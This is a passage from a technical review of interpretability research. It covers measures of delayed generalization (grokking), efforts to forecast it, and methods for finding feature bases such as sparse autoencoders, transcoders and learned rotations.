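| 16-bit addition, carry | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.031 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 16-bit addition, next bit of first number | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 32-bit addition, next bit of first number | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.79 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16-bit multiplication, carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Largest sum, previous number negative | 0.0046 | 0.014 | 0.0063 |
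| Breadth-first search, queue | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

The result for carries is strong, and it also held for 32-bit and 64-bit addition. But the abstract of the AAAI 2026 version of Naidu and colleagues' paper describes individual quiet features as "causally necessary". This is too general, because removing the feature for the next bit of the first number made no difference in 16-bit addition or multiplication, although a probe could read that bit.

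The near-zero losses also show that the addition results come from networks that had already learned the task. Those results establish that the finished network depends on the carry direction, but not that the early version of the feature caused the later drop in loss. The causal link is uncertain because many quiet features became harder to detect again in networks trained with more computation, perhaps because those networks represent the same information differently.

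### Hidden breakthroughs

An average loss can fall smoothly even if the network learns each skill suddenly, because the sudden drops come at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2026) introduced POLCA, a method for separating these drops by splitting every change in loss by example and by direction in weight space.

The method first chooses the directions. At a series of checkpoints, it finds where the loss surface curves most strongly and adds those directions to the basis, keeping each one perpendicular to the earlier ones. Between two checkpoints, the change in one example's loss due to direction b is approximately

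(slope of the example's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b),

plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along one direction, where an example's slope is −3, and 0.2 along another, where its slope is 1. The contributions are −0.3 and +0.2, so the example's total loss falls by only 0.1 and most of the improvement is hidden. POLCA adds up these contributions over training and groups examples whose curves along a direction have similar shapes.

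Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a transformer that adds three-digit numbers. Grouping the output digits by their ordinary loss curves separated them by position, such as ones or hundreds, but not by whether they involved a carry. In the purest group, 51% of the digits involved a carry. The purest group reached 97% with POLCA and 79% with an older method that splits the loss by individual weights.

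The comparison somewhat favors POLCA, because POLCA forms separate groups for each of up to 50 directions and so has more chances to produce a pure group. POLCA also discards digits whose loss rises along a direction, which removed nearly half of the digits on average. Still, one of the top two directions alone gave a group that was 90% carries, so the result does not depend on picking the best of many groups.

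The POLCA paper defines a hidden breakthrough as one that comes after the overall loss has leveled off, here after step 1,000. By this definition, 35.5% of POLCA's groups had one, compared with 1.9% for the older method and none for ordinary loss curves. The paper dates each breakthrough to the largest upward bend in the curve. When a loss is falling, this bend comes at the end of the drop, so some of the breakthroughs counted as hidden may have begun before the plateau.

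Kangaslahti and colleagues kept 26 directions for a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. For 22 of them, at least one group of examples had a simple grammatical description, such as commas that close a parenthetical phrase or line breaks that follow another line break. They chose the final descriptions by hand, after an automatic step based on parts of speech. The groups show which examples improved together, but someone still has to work out what those examples have in common and how the network handles them.

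### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Inputs needed | Cost | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical dimension | Representations, correct answers | About a minute per checkpoint on small networks | A change in the representation |
| Probe gap | Representations, correct answers, the model's readout | Fitting one linear layer per checkpoint | Whether the readout is at fault |
| Kernel-label alignment | Representations, correct answers | One table of dot products per checkpoint | A change in how well the representation matches the answers |
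| LLC | Weights, training loss | Hundreds to tens of thousands of sampling steps per checkpoint, plus tuning | A change in complexity |
| Probes for quiet features | Activations, labels for each intermediate step | Many probes per checkpoint | A step that the researcher already suspected |
| POLCA | Weights and each example's loss at many checkpoints | Slopes for every example, plus curvature calculations | Examples that improve together |

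Only the probes for quiet features test for a specific step of an algorithm, which the researcher has to propose in advance. In the permutation networks, a probe could test whether the activations encode where a permutation sends card 5. The other five measures could show when that information becomes useful, but a researcher who had not thought of cosets would not learn about them from the curves.

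## Explaining and predicting late generalization

A progress measure can describe a transition, help explain it or predict when it will happen, and each use needs different evidence. Anyone with saved checkpoints can describe a transition after the run has finished. An explanation has to identify a cause, either by deriving the change from the training rule or by altering the supposed cause and measuring the effect. A prediction can use only the checkpoints saved so far, and it needs testing both on runs that generalize and on runs that never do. Restricted and excluded loss describe how the addition circuit grew in the 2023 study, but they don't explain why a neuron settles on a particular frequency or why generalization takes so long.

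### Frequencies compete within each neuron

A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency, but after training a single one dominates. He and colleagues derived equations for this change in their attention-free network, with squaring in place of ReLU. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of the wave in the input weights and β its size in the output weights. The misalignment D, which is close to zero in trained neurons, is the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. While the weights are small, the three quantities change at these rates:

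- α changes at the rate 2pαβ cos D
- β changes at the rate pα² cos D
- D changes at the rate −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

The third rate moves D towards zero, where the first two rates are highest. A wave that starts more than 90 degrees out of step shrinks until it has turned to within 90 degrees.

Larger waves also grow faster, so a small advantage becomes a large one. For example, when D = 0 and α = √2β, β grows at the rate 2pβ². If one of two such frequencies starts 10% larger than the other, it will have grown 100-fold by the time the other has grown tenfold, making it 11 times as large. The frequencies don't affect each other in these equations, so one comes to dominate only by growing faster. He et al. prove that if all the frequencies in a neuron start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. In their simulations, a larger starting size also helped.

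The starting weights therefore largely decide which frequency each neuron will learn. But the proof assumes training on the complete table, with no unseen pairs, so it can't explain the delay by itself. To study the delay, He and colleagues trained a network on 75% of the table modulo 23 with weight decay. The network first memorized the training pairs (a, b) whose mirror image (b, a) was also in the training set. Its accuracy on the other training pairs fell to zero before it memorized those as well. At that point it could answer only the test pairs whose mirror image was in the training set.

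The neurons still contained a mixture of frequencies. Test loss fell sharply as weight decay removed most of the unneeded frequencies, and from about step 10,000 the slow cleanup described earlier brought test accuracy towards 100%. He and colleagues inferred this part of the account from the training curves and have not proved it.

### Why memorization comes first

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) explains why the neurons learn so little at first in networks with one layer of neurons and a squared-error loss. Early in training, the neurons hardly change, and the output layer learns to fit the training pairs using the neurons' random responses. The neurons learn from the error that remains, so they stop learning if the output layer fits the training pairs perfectly.

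Weight decay prevents a perfect fit, leaving a small error roughly proportional to the strength of the decay. Tian shows that this error carries information about the correct answers. In experiments on addition modulo 71, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero. Nanda and colleagues likewise failed to get grokking without some constraint on the weights. With the loss they used, however, the error never reaches exactly zero, which may be why Power and colleagues' million-step run could generalize without weight decay.

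In the next stage, each neuron learns independently by climbing an energy function,

E = ½ Σ_c s_c²,

where s_c is the neuron's total activation on training pairs with the answer c, after subtracting its average activation from every pair. E is large when the neuron responds differently to different answers. For networks that square their inputs, Tian proves that on the complete table of any group, every local maximum of E belongs to a single irrep or a conjugate pair. For addition with an odd modulus, the maxima are single frequencies, all equally high. The energy function therefore doesn't favor any frequency, which leaves the choice to the starting weights, as in He and colleagues' race.

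The amount of data matters because E depends on the training pairs. The maxima that generalize survive when there are enough pairs, but with too few, the neurons can climb to maxima that fit only the training set. Once some neurons have learned their features, the remaining error pushes the others towards features that no neuron has learned yet.

Tian's account also implies that setting the output layer's random starting weights to zero should help the neurons learn sooner, because those weights add noise to the error signal. This worked for moduli of 41, 89 and 127, and in deeper networks with little data it made learning up to ten times faster.

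### Weight decay and the length of the delay

Neither theory gives a simple formula for the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes one, based on the time that weight decay needs to shrink a memorizing network to the size of a generalizing one. As Yildirim states the result, the delay is, up to constant factors,

(1/γ) log(N₁/N₂),

where N₁ is the sum of squared weights after memorization, N₂ is the sum after generalization, and γ is the rate at which the weights actually shrink. The formula roughly fits the 2023 addition networks, in which a tenfold increase in weight decay cut the wait about sevenfold.

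It is harder to use for a single run. In the main 2023 network, decay alone would have halved the squared weights in about 350 steps, but the network took about 14,000 steps to generalize. The loss evidently counteracts the decay, so γ has to be measured. N₂ also comes from a network that has already generalized.

In *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, Lin and Wang tested how the influence of weight decay changes during the wait before generalization. They saved the complete state of a network, changed its weight decay slightly for 500 passes over the data, then restored the old value and continued training. They tried ten such changes at each of 23,926 starting points in 70 training runs, which gave 239,260 branches. The tasks were addition modulo 67, sparse parity with 3 relevant bits out of 50, and parity matching, in which the network decides whether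 two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity.

Early pulses of higher or lower weight decay had no consistent effect on when the network generalized. With later pulses, larger increases in weight decay made the network generalize sooner, and larger decreases made it generalize later. In one parity-matching run, this pattern appeared after about 5,000 passes, when test accuracy was still at chance. Accuracy took roughly another 4,000 passes to reach 90%.

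Lin and Wang also compared each altered network with the unaltered one, using the weights each had when it first reached 95% test accuracy. They mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the test loss of each mixture. After early pulses, many mixtures had much higher loss than either network, which suggests that the two had reached separate solutions. After late pulses, the mixtures had about the same loss as the two networks. Late changes in weight decay therefore changed when the network generalized but had little effect on the solution it reached.

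The parity-matching runs fit the delay formula poorly. Their total weight size stayed within about 4% of its starting value for most of the wait, even as the effects of the pulses became ordered, so steady shrinking of the weights cannot explain the change. These runs were not typical, however. Of 1,000 networks, only 177 ended with at least 95% test accuracy, and 105 had the long wait and sharp rise that the experiment required. Lin and Wang used 30 of those 105. The modular-addition runs showed the same two patterns without any such selection.

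Parity matching also shows that knowing the rule does not guarantee an early warning. The correct answers form a checkerboard on the grid of input pairs, so Lin and Wang could split the network's outputs into a checkerboard part and the rest. In the four runs they examined, restricted loss computed from the checkerboard part gave only the 50-pass warning mentioned earlier. The checkerboard's share of the last hidden layer's activations also stayed near zero until around the time test loss fell. Pulses revealed a change thousands of passes earlier, but they can't be used for forecasting, because their effect on when the network generalizes is unknown until the branches have generalized.

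### Removing the delay by design

If ordinary networks generalize late because they have an easy way to memorize, then removing it should make them generalize sooner. Yildirim tested this with two changes to a transformer. The first is the constraint described earlier, which keeps internal vectors at length 1 and limits the size of the logits. The second fixes every attention weight at one third, so the network always takes a plain average of its three input positions.

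Each change removed the delay on addition modulo 113, so training and test accuracy rose together. The first change did this even without weight decay. On multiplication modulo 113, networks with fixed-length vectors reached 95% test accuracy after about 2,200 to 2,300 passes over the data, compared with 28,000 to 31,000 for ordinary networks. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies in the logits preserved more than 99% accuracy on addition, so the faster networks appear to use the same kind of Fourier solution.

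At the lower of two learning rates, initializing the embedding with waves at five frequencies shortened training on addition by only another 12 to 15%. Finding suitable frequencies therefore seems to account for little of the training time that the constrained networks still needed.

The results are consistent with the delay formula, since a network that cannot use long vectors benefits less from building up large weights. But the support is indirect, because the constraint applies to activations and the formula concerns weights. On permutations of five objects, where the length constraint had failed, equal attention brought no meaningful speedup in ordinary networks either. Equal attention suits addition because the order of the inputs doesn't matter, so averaging them loses nothing needed for the sum.

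### Learning while the training loss is flat

In the usual picture of grokking, the training loss is near zero during the delay before the network generalizes. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, asked whether a network can also improve while its loss stays nearly constant at a higher level. A network can classify every training pair correctly with little confidence, so its loss can level off well above zero. They used two measures to track what changes while the loss is flat.

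The Fourier fraction is the share of the neurons' variation that depends only on the sum a + b. To compute it, one subtracts each neuron's average activation, then averages what is left over all pairs with the same sum. The fraction is the sum of squares after this averaging divided by the sum of squares before it. A score of 1 means that every neuron responds only to the sum. Even a well-trained network can score much lower. For example, a neuron that squares cos(wa) + cos(wb) produces

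1 + cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b)) + ½cos(2wa) + ½cos(2wb).

The squared sizes of the four waves are 1, 1, ¼ and ¼, and only the first wave depends on the sum, so the fraction is 1/2.5, or 0.4.

For the train-only refit, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used ridge regression, a least-squares method that penalizes large weights, to fit an output layer to the training pairs at each checkpoint. They then tested that layer on held-out pairs. The refit is much like the new readout used to measure the probe gap.

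The main experiment trained 20 networks, each with one layer of 512 ReLU neurons, on 80% of the table modulo 31. It examined steps 4,500 to 12,000, a period chosen before these runs began. Throughout this period, every network answered all training pairs correctly, and its training loss stayed near 1.5, varying by 6.33% to 7.81% depending on the network. Held-out accuracy rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%, and the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. In every run, the refit first reached 90% accuracy at step 6,500, more than 3,000 steps before the network did.

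The training method makes this behavior more likely. Apart from weight decay, each step has the same length however small the gradient is, so the weights keep moving when the loss is flat. The result also depends on tuning. On a stricter test, which required most of the improvement to fall within a period of nearly constant loss, 117 of 120 networks with three to five hidden layers passed at modulus 31. With one hidden layer, 9 of 10 passed at modulus 23, 4 of 10 at modulus 31 and none at 47, 61 or 101. In a one-layer transformer at modulus 113, the training loss rose by a median of 33% as held-out accuracy improved. The rise required a factor on the logits that slowly shrank during training, and the loss fell when the factor was fixed.

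Two theorems prove that one layer of ReLU neurons can behave this way. The first covers prime moduli of at least 101 and a specially chosen training set of just under half the table. The loss stays within 0.0201 of the loss from guessing and every training answer is correct, while held-out accuracy rises from zero to 100% and the Fourier fraction rises by more than 0.0998. The second covers sufficiently large prime moduli and a training set of a random 80% of the table. The loss stays within 5% of a chosen level, which can be as low as desired. The refit is accurate from the first step, but the network becomes accurate only at the end.

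Both theorems start from weights constructed for the proof, and nobody has shown that training from random weights reaches them. The first construction includes neurons that already give the right answers and others that spoil the answers to held-out pairs. The network generalizes once weight decay shrinks the harmful neurons. It must also have at least 515,302 neurons for modulus 101. The theorems show that a flat loss is compatible with late generalization, but they don't explain how a network learns the rule.

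### Alarms that need no circuit

Measures such as restricted loss cannot predict a transition because they require the finished circuit, and by the time researchers know that, they also know when the transition happened. The train-only refit avoids this problem and gave an early warning at modulus 31. But it reached 90% at the same step in all 20 runs, while the networks reached 90% between steps 9,631 and 11,665, so it did not distinguish fast runs from slow ones. In the transformers, the refit lagged behind the network.

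Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, proposed a signal based on the order of training steps. The method takes one step on a batch of examples A and then one on a batch B, repeats the two steps in the opposite order, and measures how far apart the resulting weights are. On a flat or evenly sloping loss surface the order makes no difference. Xu raises the alarm when the distance, scaled by the lengths of the steps, exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum. On a task of translating commands into actions, 12 of 13 runs generalized, and the alarm came first in 11 of them. The number of steps between alarm and generalization roughly followed

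lead = 0.149 × T^1.18,

where T is the step at which the network generalizes. This fit summarizes finished runs, because a forecaster doesn't know T. It also breaks down for slow runs. Above about 39,000 steps it gives a lead longer than T itself, yet the slowest run took about 115,000 steps.

A measure can also track a network's progress well without predicting when the network will generalize. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), five networks followed almost the same path on a plot of two measures, but the slowest took 2.9 times as many steps as the fastest.

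False alarms are another problem. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) recorded the probabilities that a network gave to the correct answers on 100 fixed training examples. They fitted a linear rule for how these probabilities change over short periods of training, and raised an alarm when the rule's error rose far above its usual level for that run. They tested several thresholds on 17 new modular-addition runs, five of which grokked.

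| Alarm when the error exceeds | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times its usual level, once | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, in two periods running | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times, once | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The middle rule, chosen in advance, raised ten alarms, of which only four were correct. The lead is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of runs, the same rule detected no grokking.

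Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked for reliable advance warnings of generalization in 466 grokking runs on arithmetic and handwritten digits. On new runs, a forecaster that combined several signals gave warning a median of 10,400 steps ahead, or 60% of the delay. But it failed when Howe altered training so that the size of the weights no longer tracked generalization. On the arithmetic tasks, no forecaster kept false alarms at or below 5%, because some runs that never generalized showed stronger signs of progress than the ones that did.

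### Forecasts from a known precursor

Howe had more success with the two-head circuit that language models use to copy from earlier text. The head that records the previous word develops before the other, so its appearance can serve as an early warning. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random starting weights. The warning came a median of 975 steps before the network learned to copy, about 15% of the training time needed. The order in which the warning appeared across networks almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977. A warning based on training loss predicted this order equally well but came only 50 steps ahead.

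The networks learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so a constant guess of 6,525 would have been wrong by at most 875 steps. The forecasts were more precise. Howe used half the runs to set a prediction interval 300 steps wide, and it contained the transition in all 15 other runs. Howe then fixed this rule before training more networks, and it succeeded in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

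To measure false alarms, Howe also trained networks that could not learn to copy, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. The alarm never sounded in these runs. In another artificial language, where knowing the previous word was useful for a reason other than copying, it sounded in all ten runs in which copying was blocked. Requiring early signs of copying as well removed these false alarms.

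The alarm's fixed lead of 975 steps over the transition did not carry over to other training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. The ratio between the two steps was steadier across 80 runs, with the transition coming at about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. Nobody has explained this ratio, but it held in all five runs of a further test with a new learning rate.

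These forecasts can be made before a network has finished forming its circuit, but only if the same circuit is already known from earlier networks. Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Large developers also usually have only one training run to observe and no blocked runs for measuring false alarms.

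## Finding a basis when the task does not supply one

In modular addition, the symmetry of the task suggested a basis of waves before anyone had looked at the weights. Researchers have no such rule for how a language model represents an open bracket or a person's name, so they have to find the basis from the network's activations, its weights or its response to interventions.

### Three features in two neurons

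Neurons are the natural first candidate, but they make poor units if the layer uses superposition. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + ... + aₘfₘ,

where x is a layer's activation vector, fⱼ is the direction of feature j, and aⱼ is the strength of that feature. There are more features than dimensions, but nearly all the strengths are zero on any one input.

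Suppose a layer with two neurons represents three features by directions 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The next layer can read a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with its direction and applying ReLU.

| Features present | Activations | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
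| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly, two active together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The arrangement is therefore useful only if the features rarely occur together. Neither neuron represents a single feature. The second, for example, goes up with feature 2 and down with feature 3. Rotating the axes doesn't help, because three features can't each have their own coordinate when there are only two.

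The activations also don't determine the strengths. Since the three directions add up to zero, strengths of (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 1) produce the same vector. A method for finding the features has to assume that the sparser description is the right one.

Researchers disagree about how badly this affects real networks. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's neurons are as sparse a feature basis as the learned dictionaries described below, so neurons are at least worth keeping as a baseline.

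### Principal components and singular vectors

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation vector, finds the direction with the largest variance, then finds the direction at right angles to the first with the largest variance, and so on. The calculation is fast and has a single answer unless several directions have equal variance.

In the example above, if the three features are equally common and independent, every direction in the plane has the same variance, so variance does not determine which pair of axes PCA returns. PCA also cannot return more directions than there are dimensions, and the directions must be perpendicular. Barez and colleagues report that PCA did worse than most other methods in recent tests of detecting concepts in language models and steering their behavior.

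The singular vectors of a weight matrix W describe what the matrix does instead of what the activations look like. The singular value decomposition finds perpendicular input directions vᵢ and perpendicular output directions uᵢ such that

W vᵢ = sᵢ uᵢ.

The singular value sᵢ is the factor by which W stretches that input direction. This calculation needs no data, so it can't account for how large the activations along each direction are. If W stretches one direction tenfold but the activations along it never exceed 0.01, that direction contributes at most 0.1 to the output. Another direction with a singular value of 1 and activations around 5 contributes about 5, yet ranks lower. Equal singular values again leave the axes undetermined. The matrix that reads out the three features has this problem, since both of its singular values are 1.22.

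### The Local Interaction Basis

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) combined the two ideas, using activations to find what varies and gradients to find what affects the next layer. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. It works backwards from the output, changing the basis twice at each earlier layer.

The first is PCA, which drops directions with almost no variance and rescales the others to a variance of 1, so that size alone no longer makes a direction look important.

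The second uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes

Jᵢⱼ(x) = change in feature i of the next layer per unit change in direction j of this one.

The slopes depend on the input x, so the method computes a table for every input, stacks the tables into one tall matrix and takes its right singular vectors (the vᵢ above) as the new axes. It then scales each axis by its singular value.

Suppose the first step leaves three coordinates p, q and r, and the next layer's features are 2(p + q) and p − q. Neither feature depends on r, so r has a singular value of zero and the method drops it, however much it varied. The coordinates p and q each affect both features, which makes four interactions. Switching to the singular vectors, (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, leaves only two. In a real network the slopes change from input to input, and Bushnaq and colleagues have not proved that their axes always give the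 sparsest interactions.

They measure the interactions that remain with integrated gradients. The attribution of feature i to direction j is

Aᵢⱼ(x) = fⱼ ∫₀¹ (slope of feature i along j, measured at α f) dα,

where f is the layer's activation vector and α scales it up from zero to its full size. If a feature computes the product of two activations, 2 and 3, each receives an attribution of 3, and the two add up to the output of 6. Using only the slopes at the final point would credit each with 6. The strength of an interaction is the root mean square of its attributions over the dataset, because a plain average would let positive and negative values cancel.

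**Modular addition.** Bushnaq and colleagues trained five transformers to add modulo 113. In the final layer, PCA kept many directions that had no effect on the answer, while the new basis kept none. In the middle layer, PCA kept about 14 such directions across the five networks and the new basis kept about 3. The new directions were not clearly purer, though. Among the ten most important directions in each of three layers, a single Fourier term explained over 90% of the variance for 74 of 150 directions in the new basis and 68 of 150 in PCA, and the difference was due to one network. Interactions between directions were sparser in the new basis across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the neurons in only three.

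The results were better on small networks that sort images into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. The new basis needed fewer interactions than PCA in every layer of all five networks. It also captured the distinction between animals and vehicles in a single direction, while PCA spread it over several. Whether an image actually showed an animal or a vehicle explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. When the researchers set each image's value along the direction to the average for its true group, accuracy on the ten categories rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This gave the network new information about the correct group, but the information could help only because later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles.

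In the language model GPT-2 small, the first four directions of the new basis tracked a word's position in the text. Most of the others had no clear meaning and were no easier to interpret than principal components. With either basis, 80 to 95% of interactions could be removed for a loss increase of 0.1. The new basis had a small and noisy advantage in GPT-2 small, and a consistent one in a much smaller story-writing model. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method falls short because language models have more features than dimensions.

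### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) allows for superposition by learning a dictionary with many more directions than the layer has dimensions. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a long list of feature strengths z, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimizes

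|h − ĥ|² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ,

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes the use of many features. The columns must have length 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and enlarging W_dec.

The penalty also shrinks the strengths. If a single feature is present with strength 1, the loss for an estimated strength z is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the estimate is therefore 0.9 instead of 1. A common alternative called TopK avoids this by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the others to zero.

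A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for the word "bank", which might usefully split into river banks and investment banks, or only into detectors for particular words. A related failure, absorption, results from the sparsity penalty in the loss. Suppose a layer represents "starts with S" and "the word short" by perpendicular directions of length 1. On the word "short" both are present, so using a separate feature for each gives a penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing halfway between them rebuilds the same vector with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a feature for "short" that includes the S direction, and the general "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short", although it should.

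Good reconstruction doesn't show that the dictionary has found the right directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated vectors by combining about 20 at a time of 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, and gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions, with only 3 close matches in one case. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real data, every kind explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

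On real language models, the same researchers compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns they held at or near random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and 0.73 for editing the model's behavior, compared with 0.72. One restricted version could still learn a considerable amount, because each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. The similar scores are therefore stronger evidence against the tests than against the SAEs.

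### Do different runs find the same features?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted two features as the same if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Barez and colleagues report less overlap, often with fewer than half the features shared between runs. These figures depend on the dictionary and on how strict the matching rule is.

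Removing some of the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features referred to word fragments more often than those of stable features did.

The unstable features together spanned much the same subspace in every run, although their individual directions differed, so they were not simply noise. The axes within a single frequency are ambiguous in the same way. A researcher who compares only individual directions would conclude that two runs differ even when their features span the same subspace.

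### Transcoders

An SAE describes a layer's output but not how the layer produced it. A transcoder imitates the computation. It receives the layer's input x and has to predict the output y:

ŷ = W_out TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out,

with |y − ŷ|² as the loss. Each feature then has an input direction that activates it and an output direction that it adds to the result.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) compared the two methods on a language model whose features they knew. The model writes children's stories, and each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 can be active at once. Descriptions of the neurons written by a language model correctly predicted whether a neuron would respond to new text 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss. The researchers could therefore treat the neurons' weight vectors as the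 correct features.

The transcoder's normalized error was 0.01 and the SAE's was 0.038. The average cosine between each neuron's true output direction and its closest match was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The test suits transcoders, because the layer has exactly the form they assume, and both methods were given the correct width and sparsity. The transcoder still reached only 0.709, so a method can have a very small error and still find inaccurate directions.

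### Learned rotations

The methods so far look for features without a hypothesis about what the network computes. Distributed alignment search, which Barez and colleagues list among the supervised methods, starts from a proposed algorithm and learns a rotation of the activations that puts one of the algorithm's variables in a few coordinates. To test a rotation, the researcher applies it to the activations from two inputs, copies those coordinates from the second input's activations into the first's, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's output matches what the algorithm would give for the first input if only that variable took its value from the second.

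The two-neuron layer from the beginning of this report, with activations (s − t)/√2 and (s + t)/√2, shows why the rotation is necessary. Suppose the first input has s = 3 and t = 1, and the second has s = 5 and t = 2. Copying the first neuron's activation from the second input to the first produces s = 3.5 and t = 0.5, which matches neither input. After a 45-degree rotation, copying the coordinate for s gives s = 5 and leaves t at 1.

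This test is causal, but a learned map that is too flexible can make a wrong algorithm pass. If the rotation were replaced with an arbitrary invertible function, that function could act as a lookup table, as long as different inputs produce different activations. It could label the activation vectors so that changing the supposed variable always leads to a vector for which the network already gives the desired answer. Almost any algorithm with the right outputs would then pass, and we would learn nothing about how the network works.

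Restricting the map to rotations rules out lookup tables of this kind but may miss variables that the network stores in a curved form. Even so, a rotation in 128 dimensions has 8,128 adjustable angles and can overfit. Researchers should test it on held-out input pairs, and repeat the search with an untrained network and with a wrong algorithm. Supervised methods cannot find a variable that nobody has proposed, but Barez and colleagues report that, where labels exist, these methods often beat SAEs at detecting and steering concepts.

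### Training the network to be readable

Another approach is to train the network so that its neurons and weights are a good basis. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every step. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

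To find circuits, they fixed as many units as possible at their average activation while keeping the loss on a task below a target. Over 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark:

1. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
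2. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
3. The sign of the copied value determines which mark the model predicts.

The neurons and attention channels involved have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model failed in this way, as did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about the complete model is stronger evidence for the circuit than the low loss of a pruned model.

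Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, showed that a small circuit found by pruning may not reflect how the full model works. Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but pruning also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a sentence about a man with "is" and one about a woman with "when". About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". In another test, the model had to choose the pronoun that matched the first of two names. Drori pruned the model using only pairs of opposite gender, and many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so the circuits had captured a shortcut that the full model did not rely on. Drori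 blames the pruning method, not the sparse training. However, Drori set the removed units to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller and perhaps less faithful circuits than the original method.

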